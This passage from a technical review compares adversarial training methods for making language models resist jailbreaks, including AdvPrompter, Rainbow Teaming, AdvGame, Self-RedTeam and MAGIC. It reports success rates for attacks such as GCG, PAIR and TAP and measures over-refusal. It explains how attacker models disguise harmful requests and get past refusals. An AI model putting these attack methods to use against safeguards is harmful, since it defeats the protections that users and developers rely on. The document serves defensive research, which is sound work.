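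The new models' failures tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so safe-completion training may not explain the whole gap.

These tests used ordinary user prompts, so they don't establish how well safe-completion training withstands optimised suffixes. A developer could try this training with AdvPrompter's data by replacing each stock refusal with a safe, useful reply. This would also help with suffixes that turn a harmful request into a harmless one, because the model could answer the harmless version. But keyword matching would no longer work for judging attacks, because it would count a safe reply without an apology as a successful attack.

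## Repeating the cycle and training attacker and defender together

Paulus and colleagues ran the cycle of attack and defence once. After they fine-tuned the model, the retrained AdvPrompter's attacks still succeeded about a third as often as those on the original model. They did not fine-tune the model again on these new attacks, and left such alternating training to later work. Several teams have since trained an attacker and a defender against each other over many steps. One of these methods, AdvGame, comes from three members of the AdvPrompter team and their colleagues at Meta.

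### One cycle of Rainbow Teaming

The AdvPrompter paper cites *Rainbow Teaming* by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) as a precedent for its defence. Their method keeps attack prompts varied by sorting them into a grid by type of harm and style of attack. A language model repeatedly rewrites the prompts, and a new prompt replaces the one in its cell only if a judge finds it more effective.

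Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on these prompts. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3% with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 95% to 0.7% with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Helpfulness dropped by only 0.5%. Paulus and colleagues left this heavily red-teamed model out of their fine-tuning experiment, so the result is some evidence that the approach also works on a well-protected model.

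They then ran the whole attack again on the fine-tuned model, and its success rate was 39%, down from the original 92%. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.4, close to the threefold reduction for AdvPrompter. In both cases, the fine-tuned model refused nearly all the old attacks but remained vulnerable to new ones from the same method.

### How AdvGame works

In AdvGame, released in December 2025 and published at ICML 2026, Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe the usual approach as training an attacker, training the defender on its prompts, and repeating until the results settle. They give their own AdvPrompter paper as the example. They say this works to some degree but is inefficient and potentially unstable. In a summary for the general public, they also call training on collected prompts "a static defense that falls behind as new attacks appear".

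The last criticism fits the 2024 experiment well, as the retrained AdvPrompter showed. The claim of instability is harder to assess, because it concerns repeated alternation, which the 2024 experiment did not include, and the support offered for it is a general textbook on numerical optimisation, not a test.

In AdvGame, attacker and defender are separate models that learn at the same time. Each training step has six parts:

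1. The attacker takes a plain request from WildJailbreak, either harmful or harmless, and writes two new versions. It tries to make a harmful request look acceptable and a harmless one look suspicious.
2. A judge, which is a third language model, checks whether each version keeps the original intent. A version that fails this check cannot win.
3. The defender answers each remaining version twice, without seeing the original request.
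4. The judge picks the better of the two answers. For a harmless request, this is the more helpful one. For a harmful request, it is the better deflection, a reply that engages with the subject and points somewhere safe without giving dangerous detail.
5. The judge compares the two versions by the defender's better answer to each, using the opposite criteria. The attacker wins with a harmful request that got more compliance, or a harmless one that got more deflection.
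6. Both models learn from their winning and losing texts.

The update uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a prompt *x* with a winning answer *w* and a losing answer *l*, the defender minimises

loss = −log σ(β[*g*(*w*) − *g*(*l*)]), where *g*(*y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*₀(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the model in training, *p*₀ is the original model, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. So *g* measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. At the start, *g* is zero for both answers and the loss is 0.69. With the paper's β of 0.1, if *g* has risen to 10 for the winner and fallen to −10 for the loser, the loss is 0.13. The model chooses between two of its own answers, whereas in AdvPrompter's defence it copied a refusal written in advance. The judge is instructed to rank a flat refusal well below a constructive deflection.

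The swapped criteria in part 5 require the attacker to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker instead won whenever the defender lost, it could succeed by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection.

AdvGame also generates its texts with a running average of each model's recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. Anyone repeating this should check the released code, because the newest weights make up 95% of the average in the printed formula, but AdvGame calls 0.95 a decay rate, which normally means they make up only 5%.

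### What AdvGame gained and cost

Zharmagambetov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o judge whether the replies to fixed prompts were harmful instead of whether they were refusals, which avoids the main weakness of keyword matching. They also ran three adaptive attacks against the finished models: PAIR, GCG and TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten prompts.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
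|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks that succeeded* | | | | |
| HarmBench, prepared attacks | 31.6% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 69.6% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 6.4% |
| DAN, hand-written role-play | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 42.0% |
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| *Harmless requests answered* | | | | |
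| WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 69.9% |
| XSTest | 82.4% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 88.0% |

PAIR and TAP succeeded about four to six times less often. This is a larger reduction than for the retrained AdvPrompter, although the models and attacks differ. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time. The AdvGame attacker writes only readable text, so the defender never trained on nonsense suffixes like GCG's. AdvGame leaves those to perplexity filters, so a developer who relies on it needs one as well.

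The models kept their general ability. MMLU scores stayed within 0.2 points, and on ArenaHard, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Qwen rose from 55.5 to 61.3 and Llama from 33.6 to 41.0. The main drawback was over-refusal by Llama, which stopped answering about 30% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. This problem did not show up on XSTest, which tests over-refusal with harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

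Zharmagambetov and colleagues blame the over-refusal on the Llama attacker, which they consider too weak to write difficult harmless prompts. They note that their copy of Self-RedTeam, a rival method, had a similar problem on Llama and answered only 72.8% of harmless prompts. But the Self-RedTeam paper reports 93.6% for its own Llama version, so a Llama attacker does not have to lead to this much over-refusal.

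The paper criticises the sequential procedure but does not test it. The closest test is a comparison with LifelongSA, which trains attacker and defender in turn for two rounds. On Llama models, LifelongSA was much safer on some tests, with 0.1% of WildJailbreak attacks and 0.7% of the role-play attacks succeeding. But it answered only 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests and scored 4.4 on ArenaHard. The two methods differ in too many ways, including the version of Llama, to blame the alternation for these low scores.

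### Keeping the attacker fixed

In one experiment on Qwen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving. Compared with full training, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 5.1% on HarmBench, from 8.5% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak, and from 10.3% to 15.0% on the role-play attacks. The attacker's learning therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the original model came without it.

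Other design choices mattered more. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, the WildJailbreak rate was 30.8%. When the newest model, rather than the running average, generated the texts, the rate was 49.5%.

The fixed-attacker result could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about AdvPrompter's data because the two set-ups differ. The fixed attacker had learned only to produce the right output format, whereas AdvPrompter is trained to get past refusals. On the other hand, the fixed attacker kept writing new prompts throughout the defender's training and disguised harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and its defender learned from comparisons. AdvPrompter's defence had 2,000 stored prompts and refusals to copy.

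### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as attacker and defender. The model receives 26,000 plain WildJailbreak requests, half of them harmless. It rewrites half of the requests as attacker, then answers all the prompts, rewritten or not, as defender. It reasons before each move without seeing the other role's reasoning. A classifier labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains points for safe answers and appropriate refusals, and the attacker loses the same number.

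Liu and colleagues prove that the defender would be safe against every prompt if this game reached a Nash equilibrium, a state where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and give the defender the worst score, −1. But the defender could then refuse everything and get at least 0, so the state would not be an equilibrium. The proof does not show that training ever reaches this state, and "safe" means whatever the reward model accepts as safe.

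In practice the gains were moderate. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 27.8% to 16.1% for HarmBench's prepared attacks, from 86.4% to 48.9% for WildJailbreak's, and from 30.5% to 18.5% for PAIR. The model still answered 97.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. To preserve conversational quality, the researchers mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers.

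The attacker and defender share one model mainly to save memory, since using two models would take about twice as much. Sharing is also meant to help the model find and correct its own weaknesses without overfitting to an outside attacker's patterns.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues object that training one model as both attacker and defender pulls its weights in opposite directions. The model may start refusing to write attacks, and if it can write harmful attacks when prompted, they consider it necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues found that Llama3.1-8B refused about 25% of rewriting tasks in the attacker role, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. Using separate models does not by itself prevent refusals, because a safety-trained Llama tends to refuse to write attacks anyway. AdvGame's attacker had to be a version of Llama with its refusals removed.

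The objection about safety is stronger, because a developer who releases a shared model also releases a trained attacker, which someone might activate with the right instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend adding extra instructions, monitoring the output with classifiers, and restricting downloads. With AdvPrompter or AdvGame, the developer can keep the attacker private.

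It is unclear whether sharing one model between attacker and defender makes the defender weaker, because even the closest comparison changes both the number of models and the rewards. That comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that also learns from scores, but with two models and swapped reward criteria. On Qwen, this version of AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam against WildJailbreak attacks (22.3% versus 41.1%, where lower is better) and only slightly better on HarmBench (14.9% versus 16.8%), but it answered fewer harmless requests.

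### Taking turns, and doing without a judge

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) also has two models but trains them in turn. It first teaches the attacker 20 known ways of rewriting a request, with worked reasoning for each. It then freezes the attacker while the defender trains, freezes the defender while the attacker trains, and repeats. This is close to the AdvPrompter cycle with many short rounds, except that the attacker writes new prompts throughout the defender's training.

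On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of HarmBench's prepared attacks fell from 36.3% to 5.5%, while the model still answered 96.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another. The attacker improved early on, the defender caught up, and the results gradually stabilized, so alternating between the two did not cause lasting instability, at least in this case.

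Attacks run against the finished MAGIC model succeeded more often than the prepared ones: 11.3% for GCG, 25.3% for PAIR and 35.6% for TAP. The choice of judge may explain part of the difference. Qwen3Guard, the classifier that supplied the training rewards, also judged the main results, while GPT-4o judged these attacks. On plain HarmBench requests, both judges classified about 25% of the original model's responses as harmful. After training, Qwen3Guard classified 1.9% as harmful and GPT-4o 13.4%. This could mean that the defender overfitted to Qwen3Guard's judgments, but Self-RedTeam, trained with a different classifier, showed a similar gap (4.7% and 19.4%), so that cannot be the full explanation.

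Adversarial Preference Learning needs no outside judge during training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, started from a data set in which each request has a preferred answer and a worse one. The attacker writes several versions of the request, and each version *x′* gets the score

score = log[*p*(worse | *x′*) / *p*(preferred | *x′*)] − α log[*p*₀(worse | *x′*) / *p*₀(preferred | *x′*)]

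where *p* is the current defender and *p*₀ the original model. A high score means that the version pushes the defender towards the worse answer. With α above zero, it has to do so more than it would have with the original model. The attacker learns from its best and worst versions, and the defender learns to give the preferred answer to the best one. Then the loop starts again.

Like AdvPrompter, this method relies on the target model's probabilities, but Wang and colleagues repeat the cycle. On Mistral-7B, the share of unsafe outputs fell from 5.88% to 0.43%, and attack success on HarmBench fell by up to 65%. The MT-bench score fell from 6.78 to 6.59. As with AdvPrompter's prompts, a rewritten request may lose its harmful meaning, and the training algorithm has no step to catch this.

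### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

AdvGame, Self-RedTeam and MAGIC each have a control in which the attacker does not learn. All three were run on Qwen2.5-7B and tested on harmful WildJailbreak prompts. They used different judges, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

| Method | Used in the control | Original model | Control | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | Attacker trained only in output format | 69.6% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
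| Self-RedTeam | Plain requests, apparently without rewriting | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% |
| MAGIC | Attacker trained in advance, then frozen | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |

MAGIC's control is the most relevant to AdvPrompter because its attacker had already learned to attack. It is also the only control that resisted attacks better than the full method, but it refused more harmless requests. It answered 91.6% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 96.8% for the full method, and 81.2% of those in XSTest, compared with 94.5%. Wen and colleagues argue for the full method because of its better balance.

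Another defender, trained on plain requests with no attacker, matched the frozen-attacker control at 12.7% but answered only 49.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. In this experiment, then, the attacker mainly helped the defender tell disguised harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. AdvPrompter's data contains only harmful requests, so it cannot teach this distinction on its own, but a developer could add disguised harmless requests without training the two models jointly.

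### A fixed data set or joint training

AdvGame's training runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Training AdvPrompter took about 16 hours on two A100s, which are older and slower, or 32 GPU-hours. Joint training can take much less compute than AdvGame. Self-RedTeam took about three and a half hours on four H200s for Llama, or 14 GPU-hours, and ordinary training on the fixed requests took just as long. AdvGame needs compute for two separate models and a large judge, which has 32 billion parameters for Qwen and 70 billion for Llama.

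A stronger reason than cost to use a fixed data set is that the developer can check and correct the prompts before training. Supervised fine-tuning also has fewer parts that can go wrong. In joint training, the prompts change as the models do, and AdvGame shows that results can depend heavily on the judge and on which model generates the texts.

Joint training is better when attackers can adapt, because the defender is continually trained on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses, not only at those of the original model. The evidence for AdvGame is also stronger, since it includes several adaptive attacks and direct tests of over-refusal. AdvGame also produces a useful attacker, which got past the original Qwen model on 55.6% of HarmBench requests within ten attempts.

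But a jointly trained defender also stops adapting once training ends. Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested theirs against the attacker from the same training step, which succeeded on 11.3% of requests for Qwen and 9.7% for Llama. Paulus and colleagues had trained AdvPrompter further against their finished defender, but Zharmagambetov and colleagues did not report doing this with their attacker, so these figures may understate how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

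Repeating the AdvPrompter cycle would be a compromise between fine-tuning once and training the attacker and defender together. Training the attacker five times would use about 160 A100-hours, even if every round took as long as the first. The developer could also inspect the data before each round of fine-tuning. Prompts from earlier rounds should stay in the training set, since a model trained only on the newest attacks might become vulnerable to the old ones again.
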